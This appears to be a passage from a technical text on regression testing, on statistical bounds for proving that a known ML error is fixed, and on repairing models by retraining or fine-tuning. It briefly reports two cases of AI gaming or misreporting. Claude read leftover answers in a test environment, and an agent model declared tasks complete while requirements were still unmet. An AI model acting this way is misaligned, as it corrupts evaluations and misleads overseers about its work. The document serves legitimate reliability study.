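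Suppose the breakfast and parking make no difference, but the failure disappears when the date is changed to 25/06/2026, since there is no 25th month, or when the word "June" is added. The engineers now hypothesize that the failure occurs when a date is written in figures, its first two numbers are both 12 or less, and nothing else indicates the month. There are 12 × 12 = 144 such dates in a year. Twelve of them, such as 07/07, mean the same in either order. The other 132, more than a third of the year, are ambiguous and could trigger the error. They form 66 mirrored pairs.

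The engineers generate variants of the reduced case, changing one thing at a time and then several together. For the hotel, they change the wording, the date, the punctuation and the message's place in the conversation. For the school bus, they would change the weather, the car's angle of approach and the moment at which the stop arm starts to extend. They keep only the variants that fall within the error class, so they would exclude cases where the arm starts to extend too late for any driver to brake.

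Systematic variation of this kind for language models goes back to CheckList (2020), a method and software tool by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues. It tests whether a model has a basic ability, whether its output stays the same after an irrelevant change to the input, and whether its output moves in the expected direction after a relevant change. The last two are metamorphic tests. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, report that CheckList helped teams find substantially more actionable bugs than ad hoc evaluation. A later tool, AdaTest, used language models to write the test cases. *ReCatcher* (2025) extended regression testing to models that write Python code and found, for example, that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

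Lee and Kahng built their own tool, which handles one failure at a time. A user marks a wrong output and explains why it is wrong. A language model generates three similar inputs that should provoke the same failure "without widening scope". If the system gets those wrong too, the stated reason is probably right. If not, the user can narrow it. The tool adds all the cases to a growing test set and suggests a change to the system's instructions.

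They tested these steps on content moderation, with simulated users who followed fixed rules. Accuracy on 20 separate comments from real websites began at 0.403. One round of revision raised it to 0.502 with the written reason and the neighbours, but only to 0.428 without them. The neighbours made each correction spread further, but they left many kinds of error uncovered. In a longer experiment, accuracy reached 0.588 after eight rounds, so the system still misjudged about four comments in ten.

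In a study with 16 people, those using the full tool built test sets of 14 cases on average, against 8 for those using a plain editor. About 52% of the cases built with the tool exposed a failure, compared with 27% of those built with the editor. Participants with the plain editor had to invent every case themselves, so the result mostly shows that a machine generates difficult examples faster than people do.

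A generated neighbour can show whether the correction worked only if the old version fails on it, so each one needs to be checked against the old version before it enters the suite. Neighbours that the old version already handles may still be useful as controls to detect overcorrection.

### The finished suite

The hotel's engineers write 12 differently worded requests and give each one five mirrored pairs of dates, using no pair twice, which makes 120 messages. They put all the dates in 2027 and fix the clock at 14 April 2026, so both readings of each date are in the future. They run each message ten times on the old version. Ten of the wordings produce the error at least once on every date. The other two happen to mention the month by name, and their 20 messages never fail, so the engineers use them as controls.

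The engineers now divide the 100 failing messages, using some for training and keeping the rest only for tests. They divide by wording, so that messages that differ only in their dates stay together. A random division could put "Please move my arrival to 07/08/2027" in training and the same sentence with 08/07/2027 in the tests, and the model might pass because it had learned the sentence. For video from a car, the equivalent is to divide by drive or location, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture.

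| Cases | Number | Use | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dates, six wordings | 60 | Training | Books the day-first date |
| Ambiguous dates, four other wordings | 40 | Tests only | Books the day-first date, or asks first |
| The recorded message | 1 | Tests only | Books 5 June, or asks first |
| Messages that also name the month | 20 | Tests only | Books the right date without asking |
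| Messages from American accounts | 20 | Tests only | Books the month-first date, or asks first |

The engineers keep the recorded message and its wording out of training, because a pass on a memorised message would be little evidence that the error is fixed. For the American controls, they resend 20 of the test-only messages from American accounts, since a model trained only on British dates might start putting the day first for everyone. The toy model that learned from one closed lane similarly began to brake for cones on the shoulder. The training data needs its own American examples for the same reason.

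Running each of the 81 test-only cases ten times gives 810 runs. To pass, the system must make no wrong bookings in any of them and ask no more than four unnecessary questions in the 200 runs that name the month. At a failure rate of 60%, the old version would make about 246 wrong bookings in the 410 runs on British ambiguous dates. Ten runs per case is a starting point, and the rarer the failure the chain wants to rule out, the more runs it needs before calling the error gone.

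Many proposed rules are looser. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* gives the example of wording a programming task in 100 equivalent ways and requiring the model to get at least 95% right. A hotel assistant that misread one in 20 ambiguous dates would meet that threshold. If the chain received 10,000 messages with ambiguous dates a year, 500 guests would have the wrong booking.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), however, make a serious case for thresholds in *CASPER*. They point out that one failed case does not necessarily mean a system with a language model has meaningfully regressed, because a better version can still get some old cases wrong. A score for the whole suite is too coarse to show what has changed. They favour judging groups of similar cases, or slices, and failing a version if its performance on any slice drops below a threshold.

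Whether slice tests are good enough depends on how much a single failure matters. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes cameras from Axis Communications that count people in shopping malls. The developers can ignore a missed person in a funny hat as long as the hourly totals are right. But a security camera that misses an intruder crawling beneath it has failed at its job. A no-repeat standard treats every known error as seriously as missing the intruder, so slice tests are useful for finding new regressions but too lenient for errors that a company has promised not to repeat.

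Anthropic uses pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. A system that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about pass@k, but a hotel guest, who gets only one booking, depends on pass^k.

Finally, the engineers store each test with the saved state, the oracle, the version of the testing software and the reason the test exists. Without the reason, someone who sees the test fail three years later may mistake it for an outdated punctuation rule and delete it. A data scientist in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, links every test to a requirement drawn from a list of things that must not happen, so when a test fails, the team knows at once which requirement the system has broken. The suite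 should stay fixed and run automatically whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it uses change, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes.

### Deciding which tests to run first

A suite of 81 short conversations runs in minutes, but a car company with millions of saved scenarios, or a hospital that needs a doctor to judge each output, must decide which tests to run first.

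Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, studied the hospital's problem. Running a new model on a thousand patient records is cheap, but if a doctor needs 12 minutes to check each prediction, the checks take 200 hours. The aim is to put the regressions, or negative flips as researchers also call them, near the front of the queue. RiskBlend scores each case on four signals:

- how close it lies to regressions that the developers have already confirmed;
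- how far the predicted probability has moved between versions;
- whether that movement takes it across or near the dividing line between two answers;
- how much the most similar training examples have changed.

The usual measure of an ordering is the average percentage of faults detected. If n cases contain m regressions, and the regressions come at positions T₁ to Tₘ in the queue, it is

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + Tₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

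If two of ten test cases reveal regressions, running those two first and third gives a score of 0.85, and running them eighth and tenth gives 0.15. A random order averages about 0.5.

Srinivasan and Raphael tested four tabular datasets, five kinds of classifier and four kinds of update with 15 random seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs. RiskBlend had the best average in all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and update. Its average ranged from 0.86 on credit card defaults to 0.96 on bank marketing, and it led the next best method by between 0.003 and 0.317. The researchers chose the size of the updates to produce a moderate number of regressions, and they did not test images or text. RiskBlend may do less well when a release contains a single rare regression, which is the case that matters most to a no-repeat standard.

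Muse and colleagues rank whole slices of tests for programming agents. Their method runs a few cases from each slice on the new version, compares the agent's logs with the old ones, and estimates which slices the new version probably handles worse. It beat random order on every dataset and at every testing budget, although random order is a weak baseline.

Selecting tests goes further than ordering them because it skips some tests entirely. In ordinary software, a tool can do this safely by tracing which parts of the program depend on the edited lines and skipping only the tests that the edit cannot affect. Qin and colleagues note that no such guarantee exists for a retrained model, because the source code does not show how the model's behaviour has changed.

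One study used simulated robot arms whose tasks consist of four steps (reach, grasp, lift and place), each with its own learned module. After updating one module, a developer can test it alone, rerun the entire task, or test it alone and rerun the task only when the first result is close. On 48 updates, the mixed strategy agreed with the reference verdict 39 times with half as much testing as full retesting. Full retesting and testing the module alone each agreed 36 times. Full retesting could disagree with the reference verdict because the reference counted any update without a measured improvement as a regression, while the strategies tolerated a small drop. The mixed strategy's lead of three updates on one task is modest, and it still gave the wrong verdict on nine updates.

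Running the tests for known errors in a good order makes sense because it reveals failures sooner, but every stored test should still run before a release. Axis runs suites of different sizes on each code change, every night and every week. This is a workable compromise, provided that the complete set runs before anything reaches customers.

### How suites fail

The most damaging failure is leakage, when the test cases influence the system they are supposed to test. An engineer may add the whole suite to the training data to fix the error thoroughly, or someone may publish the cases on a website that later becomes training text. Leakage can also happen without training on the tests. If engineers try 30 corrections and keep the one that does best on the test-only cases, they have partly fitted the system to those cases.

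This can easily happen with Lee and Kahng's tool. It uses the failed example and its neighbours to write new instructions, then adds the same cases to the test set and scores the new instructions on it. That score is bound to overstate how well the new instructions work, so the researchers' separate comments from real websites were an important check. Agents can also find answers left in the test environment. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of earlier attempts, which had not been cleared.

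Comparing accuracy across groups of cases can expose leakage. If the hotel assistant is right on all 60 training messages but only 70% of the 40 held back, it has learned the messages better than the rule. If it is right on all 100 but only 70% of a newly written batch, the held-back messages have probably leaked. A team therefore needs a supply of new cases, and requests from real guests are the best source.

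Faults in the testing software are harder to notice because the scores still look reasonable. Huo and colleagues found one in their own code for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, where blank entries were distorting an average. They fixed it and reran 506 tests without changing the model. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 tests changed their result, six for the better and five for the worse. A deliberate change in how the software scored the videos then raised accuracy to 51.1% and altered 214 results. The model got 226 tests right, down from 228, and accuracy rose only because fewer tests had a clear verdict, 442 instead of 470.

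A release rule based on accuracy would have approved both changes. The evidence comes from a retrospective study of two revisions to one system, so it does not show how common such faults are. It is still a good reason to record the version of the testing software with every result and to compare results test by test.

Unstable tests pass and fail without any visible change. In a small manual check of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) records a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The cause could be a silent change at the provider, as the paper suggests, but random variation could explain the failure equally well. Such variation is common. *You've Changed* (2025) cites a finding that for 60 to 70% of coding tasks, repeated requests gave no identical test outputs.

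It is safer to set the number of runs beforehand and count them all than to rerun an unstable test until it passes, as developers are tempted to do. If the hotel assistant still fails 60% of the time, it has a 92% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵). Accepting that one pass replaces the pass^5 requirement with pass@5, and the known error goes out with the next release. Huo and colleagues also separate random instability from results that depend on a setting. They ran each test under four settings, such as different numbers of video frames, and 30% of the clear verdicts varied between settings, which repeating a test under one setting would never have revealed.

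A test suite can also be sound but too narrow, most obviously when it contains only the recorded failure. Wider suites can miss regressions too. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, Anthropic released an instruction for Claude Code to keep its replies short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

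### What developers do in practice

Many teams are far from following this procedure. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 developers and finds that testing systems that keep changing remains difficult across industries. Van der Maden and colleagues spoke to 19 people who build products on language models, between February and May 2025. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", informal trials in which they judge the output by feel. Eleven had tried to make their checks reusable, but most had not got as far as they wanted. The same paper cites a survey at Microsoft, which found that manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' testing effort.

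The work involved explains much of this. One of the five practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed could arrange human review only about once a month, while the team changed its instructions far more often. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Most teams could manage that, though for a no-repeat standard it would be better to use 50 cases to test two or three known errors and close variants of them than to test 50 unrelated failures.

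Even a good test suite may not show what caused a failure. Van der Maden and colleagues found that developers could often see that their product was failing but couldn't tell whether the instructions, the document search or the model was at fault. With the saved state, engineers can look for the cause by rerunning the hotel's failure and changing one part at a time. If the month is still wrong after the instructions spell out the guest's date format, the model becomes the most likely cause.

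## How much testing shows that an error is gone from every copy

Suppose the hotel's corrected assistant passes its test by making no wrong bookings in 410 runs on ambiguous British dates. An assistant that still misread one such date in 200 would have had a 13% chance of passing too (0.995⁴¹⁰). A clean result can never rule out a low failure rate, but a short calculation shows how high that rate could plausibly be.

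### The bound after a clean run

Let p be the probability that the system fails on one exposure, and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the system passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 410 clean runs, the hotel can be 95% confident that p is below 3/410, or about 0.7%. At 10,000 ambiguous dates a year, up to 73 guests could still get the wrong month.

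Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without that complication cannot rule out a 3% risk of it.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a classical statement of "95% confidence" means only that if p were above the bound, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that p is below the bound. Calculating the probability that p is small requires a belief about p before the testing, and for large fleets that belief matters a great deal.

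### From one car to a fleet

If all the copies together have M exposures in a year, the expected number of repeats is Mp, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, a little smaller than Waymo's, would have 3,000 × 2 × 365, or 2.19 million, exposures a year if each car met two stopped school buses a day on average.

Suppose the company has run 30,000 independent tests of its correction without a failure, so it can put p below 1 in 10,000. If p were 1 in 10,000, then in a year one car would have a 7% chance of repeating the error, but the fleet would repeat it about 219 times, or once every 40 hours.

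For a 95% chance of no repeats in a year, (1 − p)ᴹ must be at least 0.95, which requires p to be below about 0.0513/M, or 2.3 in 100 million. To show that p is so low with 95% confidence, the company needs about 128 million passed tests. The requirement grows in proportion to the fleet:

| Cars | Exposures a year | Repeats a year if p is 1 in 10,000 | Highest p for a 95% chance of none | Passed tests needed |
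|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 0.07 | 7 in 100,000 | 43,000 |
| 300 | 219,000 | 22 | 2.3 in 10 million | 12.8 million |
| 3,000 | 2.19 million | 219 | 2.3 in 100 million | 128 million |
| 30,000 | 21.9 million | 2,190 | 2.3 in a billion | 1.28 billion |

The number of tests is always about 58 times the number of exposures they have to cover. A company can therefore fall short of its promise just by adding cars. If a fleet of 3,000 cars has a 95% chance of going a year without repeating the error, adding 27,000 cars with the same software lowers that chance to 60% (0.95¹⁰).

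Chatbots have far more chances to repeat an error than cars do. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers each harmfully with a probability of one in a million. It produces one harmful answer a day on average, but because some days have several and others none, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

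### When the bound fails

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests include each kind of situation about as often as the copies will meet it. Suppose one school bus in 100 stands in front of a low sun, the car fails at one in 1,000 of those, and the test suite contains none of them. The car could pass 128 million tests, and the fleet would still repeat the error about 22 times a year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that nobody could work out a program's reliability in one environment from its test results in another.

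Engineers wrote the hotel's regression tests to provoke the error, so the tests are not a random sample of guests' messages. They are useful for finding failures but give a poor estimate of how often guests will encounter them. They may include too many hard cases or miss the phrasing that guests use most.

The probability of failure also varies between situations, so the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M). A few bad situations can account for most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of failure for each of several hundred prompts. The highest values rose predictably as the sample grew, so the researchers could extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor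 of ten of the true figure. But a tenfold difference in risk separates the fleet with a 95% chance of a year without a repeat from the one with a 60% chance. The method also works only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the users' prompts.

The hotel's 410 runs may not be independent, because they are ten repetitions each of 41 messages that use only five wordings. If the error depends mostly on the wording, the hotel has tested only five cases, and solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives a bound of 45%. If it depends on the particular message, there are 41 cases and the bound is 7%. The 0.7% bound is right only if each run uses a message drawn independently from what guests write. Generating a million variants of one school bus scene has the same weakness, because an engineer who varies the rain and the paint may never vary the feature that causes the error.

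*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) partly addresses this problem by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that one failure directly follows another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that later work with the same kind of model found that small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

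The model must also stay the same, because each release has its own p and passes by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. Salako and Muhammad recall an older rule, by Littlewood and Wright, for continuing the tests after a failure and a fix. It keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the fix made no difference, which is more cautious than starting again from zero. If testers initially regard every value of p as equally likely and want to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will go well, 4,602 clean tests are enough. After one failure, the total rises to 9,229.

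### Identical copies do not check one another

Running one recorded scenario on 3,000 identical cars gives the same result 3,000 times, so it counts as only one test. Additional cars add evidence only when they meet different buses on different streets.

Engineers often make hardware safer by installing three units and letting the majority decide. If the units fail independently, each with a probability p of one in a million per input, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3p², or three in a trillion, as Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. But three copies of the same model fail on the same inputs, so the majority is wrong whenever one copy is, and the probability of failure stays at one in a million.

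Even programs written by separate teams don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A stop arm half hidden by a tree could cause two differently trained models to fail, so a second model is a useful check only to the extent that it fails on different inputs.

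Under strict conditions, the result of one test can apply to every copy. Copies with the same parameters give the same output if they receive the same input, start from the same internal state and do the same arithmetic in the same order. A car's internal state includes information from its sensors over the last few seconds, so two cars can receive the same camera frame and still give different outputs.

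The order of the arithmetic affects the result because computers round. In the usual format, which keeps about 16 digits, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and a single processor may do so when it handles several requests at once. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the outcome when two options are almost tied. A company that wants one test result to apply to every copy therefore has to use the same hardware and supporting software throughout, as well as the same parameters.

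A chatbot's random word choices break these conditions too. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small language models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random in proportion to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A single pass on one of those requests would have shown very little. Repeated runs of the same request with new random numbers are independent, so the 3/n rule works well for them, but it bounds the failure rate only for that exact request. Harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

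### The case against proof by testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Testing takes too long even when engineers fix each fault as it appears. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure data of six programs, in which each repair lowered the failure rate. For one program, their model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last bug would take 340,000 years. The rarest faults take the longest to appear, and removing them improves the program least. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in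 which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The same two researchers found a simple way to express how little a clean record shows. If somebody starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance of it running for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A year without failure therefore gives even odds of another. For a 95% chance of one more clean year, the fleet would need 19 clean years, with the same cars, software and streets throughout.

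*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

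Derek Jones, a writer on software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list in December 2025, and asked why anybody would test with only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify putting the cars on the road in the first place, not whether cars already in mass use have proved safe enough. The distinction matters even more for a no-repeat standard, because if customers' journeys serve as the test, any repeat of the error that the test reveals has already broken the standard.

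Strigini also accepted that the system and its surroundings never stay the same for long. He still found the calculation useful, because a company that cannot support its claim under ideal conditions certainly cannot support it under real ones.

### Simulation and weighted sampling

The tests could be run on computers. If a simulated school bus encounter lasts 20 seconds, 128 million of them amount to 81 years of driving, which 10,000 simulators running at normal speed would finish in three days. Butler and Finelli had already noted that their argument does not apply to a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that needs to act once a month would take 16 days to test to their standard.

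Simulation makes more tests possible but adds doubt about how much their results are worth. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast computers had made very long test runs feasible, but that testing was then limited by how far anyone could trust the testing software and the test oracle. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the simulator leaves out whatever triggers the error, such as glare on the stop arm. A billion more simulated passes would not reduce that chance.

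Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs with a method called importance sampling. They add a fixed list of numbers to a language model's intermediate calculations, which makes harmful answers more common, and then collect answers from this altered model. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model, P, divided by its probability under the altered one, Q. With k answers, and h equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate is

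p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

For example, if 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times more likely from that model than from the original, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find one failure. In the researchers' experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match ordinary sampling.

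This method suits known errors because the engineers already have an example of the behaviour they want to make more common. The estimate can be much too low, however, if the original model fails in a way that the altered model rarely does. Cutting the number of tests 20-fold would still leave the school bus fleet with more than six million to run.

### Counting what was known before the test

Engineers who test a correction already know what they changed and how earlier corrections turned out. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify them all. An assessor may be able to defend only a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000".

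Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable result from all the full sets of beliefs that agree with the partial statement. This caution increases the number of tests needed. For the claim about the next 46 uses, the number of clean tests rose from 4,602 to 46,861 when Salako and Muhammad kept only a rough outline of the earlier starting belief.

A strong starting belief has the opposite effect. Suppose an assessor gives a probability c that the correction is complete, so that p is exactly zero, and will say nothing about p otherwise. After k passes, the chance of M further exposures without a failure is at least the smallest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

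[c + (1 − c)(1 − x)^(k+M)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − x)^k]

where x is the failure probability if the correction is incomplete. For the fleet of 3,000 cars, this gives very different amounts of testing:

| Starting belief | Passed tests needed for a 95% chance of a year without repeats |
|---|---|
| Every value of p equally likely | 41.6 million |
| 50% sure that the correction is complete | 10.8 million |
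| 90% sure | 700,000 |
| 95% sure | None |

All these numbers are below 128 million partly because the classical calculation applies a 95% requirement twice, once to the confidence in p and once to the chance of a clean year. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high confidence before testing could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount. That is true, but the danger, as the last row shows, is that a company that is sure enough of its correction doesn't have to test it at all. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the company's confidence is justified.

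Littlewood and Strigini offer a modest way to justify confidence in a correction. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight corrections were all complete could claim 90% confidence in the next one, provided that the new error resembled the old ones. A company whose earlier corrections did not last would have to start with much lower confidence.

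A single failure defeats the argument because it proves that p is not zero, and the assessor has nothing else to rely on. The guaranteed chance of a year without failures then falls to zero, however many tests the system has passed. To guarantee a higher chance, the assessor needs separate evidence that p is very small even if the correction is incomplete.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how a company records failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a car's safety monitor that fails once after a long clean run. If the log records only that it failed, enough further passes restore the assessor's confidence. If the log also records whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm, further passes may never restore that confidence, because a good monitor might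 almost never fail in that way. The vaguer log makes the system look better than the evidence justifies. For school buses, a company should therefore count needless stops separately from failures to stop.

The same paper describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for releasing cars in stages, so that driving without failures in a small fleet supports releasing a larger one. This limits the harm if the correction is incomplete, although a failure in the small fleet still counts as a repeat of the error.

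### Where "never" can be proved

Developers can prove that an error is gone from a finite list of inputs, without sampling, if the model always gives the same output for the same input. They run each input once, and the result holds for every copy of that version on the same hardware. For a chatbot that chooses words at random, this works only if developers either make it always choose the most likely word or block the wrong outputs. Otherwise, even very unlikely words may have some chance of appearing.

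A proof can also cover a region with infinitely many inputs. The corrected toy model classifies a lane as closed if 1.6a + 1.2b is at least 1, where a is cone density and b is road roughness. Both parameters are positive, so every lane with a of at least 0.6 and b of at least 0.2 scores at least 0.96 + 0.24 = 1.2 and is classified as closed. Proofs for large networks need much harder mathematics, and they usually cover only small changes around recorded inputs.

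The guarantee covers only inputs inside the region. A closed lane where passing lorries have knocked over some of the cones might fall outside it, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. The score is then 0.88, and the car drives in. An observer would call that the same error. Nobody has a formula that picks out all the camera images showing a closed lane, or a stopped school bus, so developers cannot yet define the whole error class precisely enough to prove anything about it.

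Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ from that description. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Developers can therefore promise "never" only for inputs they have listed or for a region they have defined mathematically. For the rest of the error class, they can only give an upper limit on how often the failure will happen. For a school bus on a street that no test has covered, the company can honestly promise only a probability, such as a 95% chance of a year without repeats, and it has to state the fleet size and starting belief behind that figure.

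## Correcting the model itself

The hotel chain now has its tests, but it still has to change the assistant. A good correction fixes the recorded failures and similar cases that nobody recorded, without changing what already worked. The cases a correction must fix are called the repair set, and the cases it must keep right are called the remain set. The hotel's repair set is the 60 British messages its engineers set aside for training. Its remain set should include messages from American accounts and, ideally, everything else the assistant does well, though nobody can list all of that.

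Engineers can correct a model with methods that come with a mathematical proof of how it will behave in particular cases, but researchers have mostly demonstrated these on fairly small networks. Other methods give no guarantee about any particular case.

### Adding the failures and retraining

The simplest method is to add the failures, with the right answers, to the original training data and train again. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, so a handful of new ones has little effect on it. If the hotel's 60 messages are added to 600,000 others, they make up 0.01% of the average, and the loss can become very low while the model still gets them wrong. Engineers can give the new messages extra weight, but the model may then memorise them without learning the rule.

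Retraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will correct even the errors it is retrained on, as Fu and Li (2021) point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. They retrained an image classifier of about 60 million parameters on 50 photographs that it had misclassified. After 100 passes through the data, it still got two of the 50 wrong. Its accuracy on other photographs fell only from 83.1% to 82.1%, but the class score that changed most for each photograph moved by an average of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the retrained model was very different from the old one.

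Retraining can also be impractical. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) notes that training even SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, takes days or weeks. The original data may also be private, lost, or deleted to comply with privacy rules, and a company that bought its model may never have had the data.

### Fine-tuning on the failures

Fine-tuning the model on its failures, perhaps with some other examples mixed in, takes less compute than retraining from scratch. It usually fixes those failures, since engineers can continue training until the model gets every one right. But the model may forget behaviour it learned earlier, because the training loss no longer includes most of the examples that taught it that behaviour.

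Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this on a version of SqueezeNet that distinguishes nine kinds of object. It classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of a set of 752 unusually hard ones. In one picture of the kind they wanted to correct, the original network mistook a fox squirrel for a sea lion with 99% confidence. Fine-tuning corrected the network on all 752, but reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13 to 15 percentage points. A more limited version of fine-tuning changed only one layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy on some held-back hard photographs began to fall. This didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the network still classified at most 19.4% of the 752 correctly, compared with 18.6% before.

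The damage is hard to predict. When Fu and Li fine-tuned a classifier of handwritten digits on 50 errors, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%, but with 100 errors it fell only to 81.9%. Much depends on the step size, so testing only one can be misleading. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned another digit classifier to read digits in fog. With a step size of 0.05, its accuracy on clean digits fell by 31 points. With 0.01, it fell by only 3 points, and accuracy on new foggy digits rose by 60.

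Fine-tuning also works on very large models. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) corrected NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, an open language model with 120 billion parameters. As a programming agent, the model sometimes repeated a step that had already failed, or declared a task complete while a requirement was still unmet. The training used 1,590 successful attempts by a stronger model. It rewarded Nemotron only for matching the actions in those attempts, such as commands, and penalised any change in how it reasoned.

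They used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters W unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The corrected parameters are W + sBA, where A and B are thin matrices with relatively few numbers and s is a fixed scale. Developers usually compute this sum once, before release, and store the result.

Storing a corrected model can erase the correction, because computers keep parameters with limited precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If training moves a parameter from 1 to 1.003, rounding takes it back to 1. The median change in Nemotron was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring numbers, and rounding removed 66% of the update, measured by its overall size. In a more compressed release of the same model, rounding would have removed 93%.

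A model with an ordinary LoRA update, trained on the same examples, then solved 63.5% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.3% for the uncorrected model in the same set-up. The updated model loaded and ran normally, so the developers had no warning that the improvement had been lost. Sandha and colleagues avoided this by rounding the parameters at every training step, so that they were training the model users would get. That version solved 69.1%.

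The software that runs the model also affects whether a correction works. In trials on a smaller model, more than half the improvement disappeared when the training program ignored one kind of rounding that the serving software performed. A company therefore has to run its regression tests on the exact files it will release, using the software that will run them, because a correction that passes inside the training program may never reach customers.

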